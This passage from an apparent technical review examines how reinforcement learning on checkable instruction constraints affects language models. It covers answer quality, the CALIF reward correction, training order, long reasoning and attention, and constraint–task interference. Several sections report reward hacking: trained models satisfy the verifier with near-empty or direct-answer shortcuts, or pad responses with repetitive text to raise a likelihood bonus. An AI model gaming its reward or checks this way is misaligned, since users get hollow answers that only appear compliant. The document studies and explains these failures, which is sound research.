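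This example shows that the difficulty of obeying a constraint only partly explains the loss of quality. On prompts where the model complied both before and after IF-RLVR, quality still fell by an average of 1.26 points, compared with 2.05 points on prompts where it complied only afterwards. The largest losses came with constraints on individual words, which had been hardest for the models to satisfy before training. Responses to those prompts also became much shorter.

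The training data may contribute too. This experiment used the 29 constraint types that Pyatkin and colleagues wrote for training, and three of them tell the model to copy an instruction or request instead of carrying it out. A model could learn from these prompts that ignoring the request is sometimes right, and then ignore requests too often.

### What the verifier leaves out

Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to explain the problem. Let $x$ be the request, $c$ the constraints and $y$ a response. Then

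$$p(y \mid x, c) \;\propto\; p(y \mid x)\; p(c \mid y, x).$$

The full rule also divides by $p(c \mid x)$, which is the same for every response. The factor $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability of the response given the request alone, and $p(c \mid y, x)$ is the probability that the response meets the constraints, which is 1 or 0 if a program can check them.

One way to picture the product is to sample many answers from a model given the pencil question without the constraints, then throw away every answer with a comma or the wrong number of bullet points. The remaining answers follow the distribution on the left. They would hardly ever include three bullets that each contain only "pencils", because the model would hardly ever write that in response to the question alone. But IF-RLVR rewards only $p(c \mid y, x)$, so those bullets get the same reward as a worked solution that meets the constraints.

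This explains what the reward omits, but $p(y \mid x)$ doesn't measure correctness. A model that often miscalculates 7 × 12 will assign high probability to a fluent wrong answer.

The obvious remedy is to add a bonus for responses that are probable given the request. Yoon and colleagues measure this with the average log-probability per token under the model from before training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

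$$\ell(y; x) = \frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Without the division by length, each extra token would lower the score, which would favor short responses. But a model can raise the average by adding tokens that are easy to predict, such as repeated phrases. Qwen3-1.7B did this when the researchers rewarded the average directly. Its responses grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and their quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91, below the 2.16 it reached with plain IF-RLVR.

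### How the corrected reward works

CALIF gives a bonus only when the average log-probability falls within a certain range. Before training starts, the model writes one response to the full prompt and another to the request alone. The researchers score both with the formula above, still conditioning on the request alone, which gives a lower bound $\ell_0$ and an upper bound $\ell_1$. During training, a response with score $\ell$ and verifier reward $r_{\text{ver}}$ receives

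$$r = \begin{cases} r_{\text{ver}} & \text{if } \ell < \ell_0, \\ r_{\text{ver}} + \alpha\,\mathbf{1}[r_{\text{ver}} > 0] & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1, \\ 0 & \text{if } \ell > \ell_1. \end{cases}$$

The bonus $\alpha$ is 0.1 in the main experiments. Suppose the bounds for the pencil prompt are −1.6 and −0.8, and three responses satisfy both constraints. The empty bullets might score −5 and receive a reward of 1. A worked solution in three bullets might score −1.2 and receive 1.1. Three bullets that repeat the same phrase many times might score −0.4 and receive 0. If the lower bound exceeds the upper one, no response receives the bonus, and only responses above $\ell_1$ lose their reward.

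A bonus of 0.1 can affect training as much as a reward of 1, because training compares the responses in a group with each other. If all of them comply, earning a reward of 1, and half also get the bonus, the average reward is 1.05 and the standard deviation is 0.05. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1 and −1, as large as if half the responses had failed the verifier. This may be why the method worked at every value of $\alpha$ that the researchers tried, from 0.001 to 1.

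Qwen3-1.7B's quality fell to 2.16 without the lower bound, the same as with plain IF-RLVR, and to 3.51 without the upper bound. A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model could keep quality at its original 3.98, but compliance then rose only from 22.22% to 23.00%, compared with 28.78% under CALIF.

However, CALIF kept on average only about 43% of IF-RLVR's gain in compliance across the five configurations. Some of the lost compliance came from responses like "config", which few users would miss, but the averages don't show how much.

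### How far to trust the judges

The quality scores for the trained models come from a single language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which was prompted to rate helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and creativity. A short answer can lose points for depth even when the constraint requires it to be short. The same judge also compared responses from CALIF and IF-RLVR in pairs, in both orders, and preferred CALIF's in 1,065 cases and IF-RLVR's in 222. This rules out some effects of the rating scale and presentation order, but the judge could still favor the same kind of response in both the ratings and the comparisons.

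Three other instruction-following benchmarks give a broader check because they score responses against detailed criteria. CALIF improved on the starting models in 40 of 45 comparisons, and IF-RLVR did so in 14. IF-RLVR did better on the criteria closest to its training constraints, as expected if it had learned to satisfy the verifier. Pyatkin and colleagues had also found a loss of quality with an older judge, GPT-4.1. It rated the responses from before IF-RLVR as better when the constraints were removed from the prompts, and the AlpacaEval score of their Tülu 3 model fell from 33.5 to 21.3.

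A judge is less reliable when training optimises for its verdict. *Precision over Diversity* (2026) reports that language-model judges missed many false responses when they supplied the reward, which led to severe reward hacking. It also reports that training only on constraints a program can check worked better. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* separates cases where the judge credits a criterion that the response doesn't meet, which better judges would help with, from cases where the criteria themselves favour worse responses, which they wouldn't.

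A judge can also give credit for superficial compliance. In *UNSPECIFIC*, Sharma, Kaur and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 Mini write news articles with 39 constraints each. A judge found that the articles met 89.7% of the constraints, but summaries of them a quarter as long met only 48.4%. The researchers infer from the drop that many constraints affected only minor details. That is probably true of some constraints, but any summary drops details, including ones the user asked for and would want to keep.

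### Fewer solved mathematics problems

A program can check answers to mathematics problems, so researchers can use them to test whether IF-RLVR affects correctness without relying on a judge. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* reports a large drop in correctness. As IF-RLVR progressed, the share of AIME problems that the model solved at least once fell for every number of attempts tested, from 4 to 32. On a fixed set of mathematics problems, the share for which the model gave no correct response in repeated sampling rose from 20.3% to 64.1%.

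Other results show little or no loss. The Tülu 3 model that Pyatkin and colleagues trained with IF-RLVR scored 83.2% on GSM8K, down from 84.3%. Unlike the Qwen3-8B base model, it had already been through supervised fine-tuning and preference training. A separate IF-RLVR version of Qwen3-8B-Base, from the paper that reported the large loss, answered slightly more MathIF problems correctly than the starting model. It had trained for 720 steps, compared with 100 for the version in the main experiments, so longer training on constraints doesn't always reduce accuracy. However, MathIF's prompts contain constraints, and the model may respond differently to plain problems.

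### Opening with the answer

The loss on plain problems came with a change in how responses began. The researchers used a program to classify responses by their first 64 characters. It counted openings such as "To solve" and "Let's" as the start of a derivation, and openings such as "Answer:" and "The answer is" as direct answers. During IF-RLVR, derivations became rarer and direct answers eventually dominated.

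The change was visible in the first token. After IF-RLVR, "Answer" became the most probable first token on AIME problems for both Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Before training, its average probability was only 1.9% in one model and 0.4% in the other. Math-RLVR shifted the models towards "Alright" and "To" instead.

A model that starts with the answer to a hard problem has to do in one pass through the network what would otherwise take hundreds of tokens of working. The constraint verifier doesn't reward derivations, and each extra sentence could use a forbidden word or exceed a limit, which probably explains why training favoured short, direct responses. By the end of IF-RLVR, 40.1% of responses to a set of instruction-following prompts were shortcuts with little content, up from 4.5% before training. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which also wrote the five-number response above, classified the responses.

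The preference for direct answers was hard to prevent. In one experiment, the researchers first fine-tuned the model on 50 correct solutions that all began with a derivation. In the version with the gentlest fine-tuning, the share of responses to AIME problems that began with a direct answer rose from 3.3% after 70 steps of IF-RLVR to 100% by step 100.

### A different route or a lost ability

IF-RLVR could have damaged the model's ability to do mathematics, or only changed how often the model uses it. To find out which, the researchers forced the IF-RLVR models to begin with a token or phrase that leads into a derivation, then let them continue freely. This raised best@32 for both model families on both AIME and MATH-500. Forcing the opening changed none of the models' parameters, so the ability behind the additional correct answers must have survived training.

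The changes in token probabilities also fit this explanation. The researchers took responses written by each original model and compared how the original and trained models predicted each next token. For IF-RLVR on AIME, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their predictions at the first token was 0.595 for Qwen3-8B-Base and 0.680 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, close to the maximum possible value of 0.693. In the long middle of the responses, it was below 0.01, so once a derivation was under way, the trained models would continue it much as the original models would.

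The reverse test gave less consistent results. Forcing the original Qwen3-8B-Base to begin with a direct answer lowered best@32, but doing the same to Qwen2.5-Math-7B had no effect or even helped. A model can still work through the problem after writing "Answer:", so the opening doesn't fully determine what follows. The evidence supports a change in how the model approaches problems as a major cause of the loss, but it doesn't rule out other damage from IF-RLVR.

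### Constraints first, then mathematics

If the ability survives, later training on mathematics might bring it back into use. But RLVR can only reinforce correct responses that the model samples, and it also needs incorrect ones, because a group with identical rewards gives every response an advantage of zero. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, a group of $G$ independent responses has mixed outcomes with probability

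$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G.$$

A group of eight responses has an 83% chance of including at least one correct answer if the model solves the problem 20% of the time, but only an 8% chance if it solves the problem 1% of the time. Problems that the model can solve, but rarely does, can therefore be nearly useless for training.

The researchers continued training the IF-RLVR model with Math-RLVR and sampled repeatedly from it on the same mathematics problems before and after 20 steps.

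| Outcome of repeated sampling | Before Math-RLVR | After 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Never correct | 65.6% | 50.8% |
| Sometimes correct | 33.6% | 1.6% |
| Always correct | under 1% | 47.7% |

Math-RLVR quickly made the model reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. After that, the model had almost nothing left to learn from on this set, and half the problems remained unsolved. It also didn't go back to opening its responses with a derivation. Math-RLVR from the original model left only 11.7% of problems unsolved, but that run was much longer. Running Math-RLVR for more than 20 steps after IF-RLVR might also have helped, particularly if the training problems, which differed from those in the table, still gave mixed outcomes.

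### Mathematics first, then constraints

Reversing the order caused a different problem. When the researchers applied IF-RLVR to the Math-RLVR model, compliance rose on both IFEval and IFBench, but mathematics accuracy fell sharply. They then repeated the second stage with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, the model that the penalty holds training close to. The training objective becomes

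$$\mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where the divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the current model $\pi$ has moved from the reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Low values of $\beta$ only delayed the loss in mathematics. The highest value they tried, 0.12, mostly prevented it but gave the smallest gain in compliance. No value kept the mathematics accuracy and matched the compliance gains of training without a penalty. The penalty applies to every change in the model's output, including the changes it needs to make to obey constraints, so some trade-off is to be expected.

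Each setting was trained only once, which matters most for this comparison of training orders, where each result comes from a single sequence of runs.

### Evidence from larger training pipelines

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes an NVIDIA pipeline that trains models on constraints and then on mathematics, with much better results. The table shows percentage scores for two reasoning models.

| Model and stage | AIME 2025 | IFEval |
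|---|---|---|
| 8B, before constraint training | 75.1 | 45.5 |
| 8B, after constraint training | 72.3 | 83.3 |
| 8B, after mathematics training | 80.2 | 84.7 |
| 14B, before constraint training | 81.8 | 56.2 |
| 14B, after constraint training | 82.3 | 81.3 |
| 14B, after mathematics training | 83.3 | 84.3 |

Constraint training lowered the 8B model's AIME score by 2.8 points, and mathematics training then raised it by more than that without lowering the IFEval score. When the developers skipped the constraint stage, they got very similar results in mathematics, so training on constraints first had done no lasting harm.

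Several differences could explain why NVIDIA's models fared better than Qwen3-8B-Base. They had already learned to write long chains of thought, which makes an immediate answer less likely. Their constraint training also rewarded quality. NVIDIA had found that rewarding compliance alone lowered scores on ArenaHard, a test of how well answers match human preferences, so it gave compliant responses extra reward based on a model of human preferences and gave non-compliant ones nothing. In mathematics training, NVIDIA mostly left out problems that the model always or never solved, and sampled at a high temperature to restore variety in its responses. The published results don't show which of these differences mattered most.

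NVIDIA's experience also suggests that no single training order is best for every model. The first pipeline trained the model on human preferences before constraints, and the reverse order gave much worse results. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) puts constraint training first, with a plain verifier, and relies on later stages to restore the answer quality lost in that training. It attributes the change of order to better fine-tuning data and more complex training tasks, which had altered how the model behaved during reinforcement learning.

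## Long reasoning and attention to the instruction

Rewards and training order partly explain why models break constraints, but how a transformer processes its own text may also matter. Fu and colleagues suggest that a long chain of thought puts more text between the constraint and the answer and may dilute the model's attention to the constraint.

### Dilution, distance and competition

Attention weights come from the same softmax function as token probabilities. If earlier token $j$ has a score $s_j$, its weight is

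$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}.$$

Attention weights sum to one, so any weight on the chain of thought reduces the weight left for the prompt. Each new reasoning token adds a term to the sum and puts more distance between the constraint and the answer. According to the hypothesis, both effects weaken the constraint's influence on the answer, so compliance should fall as the chain gets longer.

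Suppose one token states the constraint and there are $n$ other tokens. If all the attention scores are equal, that token's attention weight is $1/(n+1)$. If its score is higher than the others by $g$, its weight is $e^g/(e^g + n)$.

| Other tokens | $g = 0$ | $g = 5$ | $g = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.99% | 59.7% | 99.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 12.9% | 95.7% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 1.5% | 68.8% |

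If all tokens have equal scores, the constraint gets almost no attention weight in a long context. But it gets half the weight if its score is $\ln n$ higher than the rest, where $n$ is the number of other tokens. That difference is only 6.9 for 1,000 tokens and 9.2 for 10,000. Training can teach some of a layer's attention operations, called heads, to give constraints very high scores, so a long chain of thought doesn't necessarily keep the model from attending to the instruction.

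Attention can't stay sharp if the text keeps growing, though. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that if the highest and lowest scores differ by at most $\delta$, no token among $n$ can get more than $e^{\delta}/n$ of the weight at the standard softmax temperature of 1. They measured $\delta$ in the heads of Gemma 7B on about 4,000 tokens of code and found an average of 5.82. With that spread, a head attending to 10,000 tokens could give any one of them at most 3.4% of its weight. But the sharpest head in the smaller Gemma 2B had a spread of 14.78, so the bound has no effect on it until the text exceeds 2.6 million tokens.

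Several models also adjust attention for length by multiplying the attention scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the context length, which widens the gaps between scores. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) shows that the right factor depends on how many tokens have scores close to the highest one, so length alone doesn't determine how far attention spreads.

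The content of the added text matters in experiments too. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) tested whether small models could recall a four-digit code that a long text assigned to a noun such as "river". With up to 32,000 tokens of neutral filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B still recalled at least 96% of the codes. Its accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% when the filler consisted of similar statements, some of which gave the same noun a different code. In a chain of thought, a long stretch of text full of commas might similarly compete with an instruction not to use them, and could lead the model to keep using them.

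Length may still do some harm by itself. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) extended multiple-choice problems to 30,000 tokens with irrelevant text. Llama-3.1-8B could recite the relevant text exactly for 970 of 1,000 problems, but its accuracy fell by 24.2%. Accuracy also fell when they hid the irrelevant tokens from attention, leaving only the distance those tokens created. Liu disputes that control because hiding tokens leaves a gap in the position numbers that never occurs in training. In the recall task at 32,000 tokens, hiding the filler lowered accuracy by 46 points, while leaving it visible did not lower accuracy.

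### Prompting models to reason

In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) provided the first systematic evidence that reasoning can lower compliance. They tested models on IFEval with the original prompts, then with an added request to think step by step about the constraints before answering. They report that 13 of 14 models did worse when asked to reason, although their table lists only 13 models, 12 of which did worse. The next table gives some of the results as the percentage of constraints satisfied.

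| Model | Direct answer | Prompted to reason |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 75.2 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 85.6 | 77.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5 | 79.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.2 | 84.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6 | 90.2 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 53.0 | 56.4 |

Built-in reasoning lowered scores much less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.2 with its own thinking mode on and 90.6 without it. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, scored 83.3 against V3's 85.2, though R1 also had further training. The drops may not be small because the reasoning is built in, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 also lost less than a point when prompted to reason.

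Li and colleagues read the cases where reasoning changed the result and found that it helped with structure, such as producing valid JSON or putting quotation marks around the whole response. It also helped with unusual demands on wording, such as using the letter q six times or leaving out the final full stop.

They also found two ways in which reasoning hurt instruction following. Models planned the content and neglected simple rules, such as a word limit or a ban on capital letters. Models also added helpful extras that broke a rule, such as an English translation in a response that had to be entirely in another language. In one example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to repeat a request and use no commas. With reasoning, it copied one more sentence of the prompt than it did without, and that sentence contained a comma.

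Adding a translation looks more like a habit of being helpful than like forgetting a distant instruction, and reasoning gives the model more opportunity to act on that habit. Some of the measured drop may also come from scoring. In another example, an Italian haiku had no commas, but the researchers counted a violation because the reasoning before it contained commas. If this happened often, the drop partly reflects text that isn't part of the answer.

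### Measuring attention to the constraint

To look for a cause, Li and colleagues defined *constraint attention*. They first had GPT-4o mark the parts of each prompt that state a constraint, which gives a set $C$ of token positions. Let $a_j^{(l,t)}$ be the weight on prompt token $j$ in layer $l$ when the model generates token $t$, averaged over the layer's heads. Constraint attention is the average over the marked tokens:

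$$\alpha^{(l,t)} = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{j \in C} a_j^{(l,t)}.$$

They then averaged this over the answer tokens, excluding the reasoning, and subtracted the value with reasoning from the value without it. The difference was usually positive, meaning that attention to the constraint was lower after reasoning. The drop was larger on average where reasoning had hurt compliance than where it had helped, particularly in the early and middle layers. The published plots cover only two models, with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters.

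Much of the drop in attention is unavoidable. When the model reasons first, its answer comes after more text, so the average attention weight on any given prompt token tends to be lower, whether or not the model is still using the constraint. The difference between cases where reasoning helped and cases where it hurt is therefore more informative than the drop itself.

Averaging over heads can also hide the heads that matter. In a layer with 16 heads, a head that puts all its weight on the constraint contributes only 6% to the layer's average. If the other 15 heads spread their attention more widely, the measure could fall sharply even if that one head still transmits the constraint perfectly.

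If dilution were the main cause, longer reasoning should reduce compliance more. Li and colleagues correlated reasoning length with the resulting change in compliance, and on IFEval the correlations ranged only from −0.18 to 0.15 across models. The two most negative correlations came from the two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which had learned to write long chains of thought. That fits the hypothesis, but a correlation of −0.18 accounts for only about 3% of the variation, and neither model showed a clear effect on ComplexBench, a benchmark with more complicated instructions.

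### Switching thinking on and off

A prompt that asks for reasoning also changes the wording that the model responds to. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, avoided most of this problem by using Qwen3 models, which have a thinking mode that can be turned on or off. Switching modes changes a signal in the template around the task prompt, but not the prompt itself or the weights. The program scored only the final answer. The table gives the percentage of IFEval prompts on which each model satisfied every constraint, and the percentage on which the result switched between pass and fail.

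| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on | Change | Switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 62.48 | 58.96 | −3.52 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 73.01 | 70.61 | −2.40 | 13.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.05 | 73.75 | −1.30 | 11.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.52 | 75.97 | −0.55 | 10.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.16 | 73.94 | −2.22 | 11.5 |

The averages combine gains and losses. For Qwen3-14B, thinking turned failures into passes on 4.8% of the prompts and passes into failures on 5.4%. Some results would probably switch after any small change to the input, so it is more useful to know which kinds of constraint the model followed more often with thinking and which it followed less often.

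Thinking improved results by an average of 5.3 percentage points on constraints that require counting or coordination across the whole response. These were the number of words, the frequency of a letter, the number of highlighted sections or placeholders, and the first word of a given paragraph. Thinking lowered results by an average of 8.5 points on constraints where a single slip is enough to fail, which included all capitals, all lower case, no commas, quotation marks around the response, an exact closing phrase, repeating the prompt, giving two separate responses, adding a postscript and answering in a given language. It neither consistently helped nor consistently hurt on the other 11 types.

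Senthil Kumar formed these groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, so the split in Qwen3 partly reflects how the groups were chosen. Four models from Tencent's Hunyuan family provide a fairer test, because the groups were already fixed. In all four, thinking raised compliance with the counting and coordination constraints by 10.6 to 20.1 points and lowered it for the exact-form ones by 5.3 to 9.6. Compliance with every constraint in a prompt rose in three of these models and stayed the same in the fourth. The effect of thinking also varies in newer models. *SyntaxBench* (2026) found that Qwen3.6-27B did better without thinking on some character-manipulation tasks, while Gemma4-31B did equally well either way on those it had nearly mastered.

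Dilution alone can't explain why thinking helps with a word count but hurts with a comma ban, since the two instructions can be equally far from the answer. The chain of thought may help the model plan a word count but do little to help it avoid commas. If so, dilution could still contribute to the losses.

Longer answers account for much of those losses, because each extra sentence is another chance to write a comma. When Senthil Kumar compared only pairs of answers with similar word counts, the loss on exact-form constraints shrank from 8.5 points to about 2. This comparison leaves out the cases where thinking changed the answer's length most, so it can't show exactly how much of the loss comes from length. The length of the chain of thought correlated positively with success on exact-form constraints (0.18), the opposite of what dilution predicts.

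Senthil Kumar also used activation patching on constraints whose result switched between thinking off and thinking on. For exact-form constraints that the model had followed only with thinking off, he copied activations from the thinking-off prompt into the thinking-on run, one component of one layer at a time, and the model then wrote a new response. At least one patch restored compliance in 52% of 156 cases. The patch changed only how the model had processed the prompt, so many of these failures don't seem to be an inevitable result of the text that follows the prompt. But the patch may also have changed the chain of thought, so the experiment doesn't hold distance or content fixed.

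Models may be less likely to follow some instructions that apply only late in an answer. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) tested whether models still follow formatting instructions while doing another task. Compliance with a required closing phrase fell by 50% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and by 17% for o4-mini and Llama-3.3-70B, while compliance with a ban on commas stayed at or near 100%. The paper's explanation is that a comma ban applies at every token, whereas a closing phrase becomes relevant only after hundreds of tokens. However, compliance with an instruction to write entirely in capitals, which also applies throughout, fell by 17% to 22%.

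### Longer and shorter chains of thought

Fu and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning length more directly on MathIF. They sorted each model's responses into six groups by the length of the chain of thought. In all three models they plotted, including Qwen3-32B, compliance fell from the shortest chains to the longest.

Problem difficulty could explain this pattern. Hard problems lead to longer chains, and many models also comply less on them, as Qwen3-32B did on the AIME. Suppose a model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning on easy problems and complies 70% of the time, but writes 10,000 on hard ones and complies 20% of the time. Compliance would then fall steeply with length even if a longer chain on the same problem had no effect. Comparing long and short responses to the same prompt would control for difficulty. The researchers also stopped every response at 16,384 tokens, so some of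 the longest chains may have left no room for a complete answer.

Forcing a model to reason longer on the same problems largely controls for difficulty. Fu and colleagues did this by adding the word "Wait" each time DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B tried to end its chain of thought. On the GSM8K problems, the average share of constraints satisfied fell steadily as they raised the number of forced continuations from two to eight. This is better evidence that extra reasoning can cause non-compliance, although it comes from one small model and 90 easy problems. It also doesn't show whether compliance fell because there was more text between the instruction and the answer or because of what that text said. "Wait" prompts the model to doubt what it has written, and a model that keeps reconsidering a finished solution may write a less orderly answer.

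The researchers also trained the same model further with reinforcement learning and capped the length of its responses. Responses over the cap earned no reward, which encouraged shorter reasoning.

| Length cap | Every constraint satisfied | Share of constraints satisfied | Mathematics average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 17.14 | 36.62 | 36.13 |
| 1,000 tokens | 19.05 | 39.88 | 28.73 |
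| 2,000 tokens | 16.43 | 36.75 | 36.32 |
| 4,000 tokens | 16.91 | 35.87 | 40.03 |
| 8,000 tokens | 14.29 | 34.13 | 39.82 |

The share of constraints satisfied falls at every step as the cap rises. But the highest and lowest rates of full compliance, 19.05% and 14.29%, differ by only 20 of MathIF's 420 prompts, which could be due to chance. The caps also changed what the model learned, since the strictest one lowered its mathematics score by more than 7 points.

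### Repeating the constraint before the answer

If distance is the problem, moving the constraint closer to the answer should help. After the model finished its chain of thought, Fu and colleagues added "Wait" and repeated the constraint before letting the model answer.

| Model | Compliance | With repetition | Correctness | With repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 17.14 | 21.66 | 31.67 | 22.38 |
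| Qwen3-32B | 43.81 | 59.29 | 70.00 | 63.81 |

For Qwen3-32B, repetition produced 65 more fully compliant responses and 26 fewer correct ones. If correctness and compliance were independent in each condition, the share of responses that were both correct and fully compliant would rise from about 31% to 38%. For the smaller model, it would fall slightly, from 5.4% to 4.8%.

The gain for Qwen3-32B is too large to be chance, so the model could have complied on many prompts where it hadn't. It is harder to tell whether distance was the reason, because repeating a constraint does more than bring it closer. A second copy doubles the number of tokens stating the constraint that attention can draw on, and it signals that the constraint matters. To isolate distance, researchers could put the second copy at the start of the chain of thought instead of the end. They could also add a reminder at the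 end to check the constraints, without restating them.

For some models, the distance between the constraint and the answer is not the main obstacle. When the constraint appeared right before Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B's answer, the model's share of satisfied constraints rose only from 32.26% to 33.14%. Its training had rewarded final answers, and it may never have learned to follow such constraints, however close they were to the answer.

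The same model's correctness fell from 51.90% to 30.00%. Since its compliance barely rose, the effort of obeying the constraint can't explain much of that loss. More likely, the inserted text disrupted an otherwise finished solution. In models that do respond to the repetition, extra attention to the constraint might also reduce attention to the problem. Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, predict this in a simplified model of attention, where boosting an instruction too much suppresses information needed for the task. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) also suggests that excessive attention to constraints can interfere with reasoning.

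### Changing attention instead of measuring it

Lower attention to a constraint may accompany a failure without causing it, because a hard problem could reduce both attention and compliance. A high attention weight also doesn't guarantee influence, because later layers can override the information attention brings in. In Rana's experiments with banned words, models gave the ban nearly the same attention whether they obeyed it or not. A model can also retain a constraint while giving little attention to its wording in the prompt. If the chain of thought restates the constraint, for example as "no commas, three bullet points", the model can attend to that restatement instead, and other tokens can carry the same information in their activations.

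Researchers can better test whether attention affects compliance by changing the attention weights while the model writes. Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025), in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, did this with seven models. Whenever the instructions received less than 10% of a head's attention, their method raised the scores of the instruction tokens to bring the share up to about 10%. On average, the models followed every instruction in 51% of IFEval prompts, up from 43%. In five-turn conversations, compliance fell by an average of 9.3% from the first turn to the last, compared with 18.2% without the boost.

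More attention to an instruction can therefore improve compliance, but this doesn't show that too little attention caused the original failures. A boost might help a model override a habit even when it had already processed the instruction. Venkateswaran and Contractor also note that the responses in their tests weren't particularly long. *Attention-Aligned Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2025) does steer attention during reasoning, and its method outperformed the same method without steering on every benchmark. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) attributes errors in later reasoning steps to attention on earlier ones, but a drop in performance alone doesn't show that attention is responsible.

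A direct test would use prompts where a model complies with thinking off and fails with it on. Researchers would keep the failed run's chain of thought unchanged and have the model regenerate only the answer, with attention to the constraint raised to its level in the successful run. As a control, they would give the same boost to an equal number of other prompt tokens. If dilution caused the failures, compliance should recover only when the boost goes to the constraint.

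In the reverse test, which matters just as much, researchers would take runs where the model complied without reasoning first and lower its attention to the constraint to the level seen after a long chain of thought. If the model still complied, the loss of attention alone would not explain why it fails after reasoning.

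## When a constraint makes the answer worse

Adding a constraint can make a model fail a problem it would otherwise solve. This is one form of *interference*, which is a fall in correctness caused by adding a constraint or a fall in compliance caused by working on the task. Some of these failures are unsurprising. For example, a tight word limit can leave no room to work through the problem. Failures are harder to explain when a correct answer could easily satisfy the constraint, as with a ban on commas.

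### Fewer correct answers on MathIF

Fu and colleagues gave 23 models the MathIF problems with and without the constraints. Of these models, 21 solved fewer problems with the constraints. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for seven models.

| Model | Without constraints | With constraints | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 52.86 | 31.67 | −40.1% |
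| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 59.76 | 36.43 | −39.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 67.14 | 50.95 | −24.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 71.43 | 64.29 | −10.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 72.62 | 70.00 | −3.6% |
| s1-32B | 62.86 | 60.95 | −3.0% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | 65.48 | 67.62 | +3.3% |

The smallest changes could be chance. Qwen3-32B lost 11 problems out of 420 and Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B gained 9, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B lost 68.

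All six models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 lost at least 19% of their correct answers. Fu and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning may be the cause. But s1-32B also had only supervised fine-tuning and lost 3%, while DeepScaler-1.5B, which had reinforcement learning as well as distillation, lost 37.7%. Something specific to the DeepSeek models may matter more than the type of training.

The models that obey constraints most are not the ones that lose the most correctness, which counts against Fu and colleagues' other suggestion, that obeying constraints makes the mathematics worse. Across the 23 models, the correlation between full compliance and the relative change in correctness is only 0.12, and its sign is the opposite of what this explanation predicts. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B does fit the explanation, because it mostly ignored the constraints and lost no correctness. But Qwen3-32B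 obeyed them nearly three times as often and lost little, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B rarely obeyed them and lost the most.

Scoring may explain some of the fall, because a right answer can fail to exactly match the reference if a constraint requires capital letters or another language.

### Constraints taken from a correct answer

Some MathIF constraints, such as having to answer in a language the model writes badly, make a problem harder for that model. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* avoids this by using only constraints that the model has already satisfied without being told to.

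The model first answers each request without constraints, and the researchers keep only the requests it gets right. They then derive five constraints from each correct response, one each on length, keywords, style, method and structure. They add the constraints to the request and have the model answer again. If a model solved the pencil problem in four sentences without using the word "metal", the new prompt might ask for at least four sentences and ban "metal". The first response already meets both conditions, so the model can write a correct answer that follows them.

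The resulting measure, SustainScore, is the share of successes that survive:

$$\text{SustainScore}_M = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{X}_{\text{succ}},\; C \sim \text{Gen}(M(x))}\big[\,J_x(M(x \oplus C))\,\big].$$

Here $M(x)$ is the model's response to request $x$, $\mathcal{X}_{\text{succ}}$ is the set of requests the model answered correctly, $C$ is the set of constraints derived from $M(x)$, and $x \oplus C$ is the request with the constraints added. $J_x$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Programs extracted the length and keyword constraints, and Qwen3-32B described the method, style and structure. When the researchers checked 200 constraints by hand, 195 matched the original response.

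They tested 21 models on mathematics, on questions that require combining several facts, and on programming. These are some of the scores, in percent.

| Model | Mathematics | Multi-fact questions | Programming | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7 | 85.0 | 92.6 | 91.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct | 97.8 | 83.2 | 84.7 | 88.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 92.2 | 62.4 | 92.1 | 82.3 |
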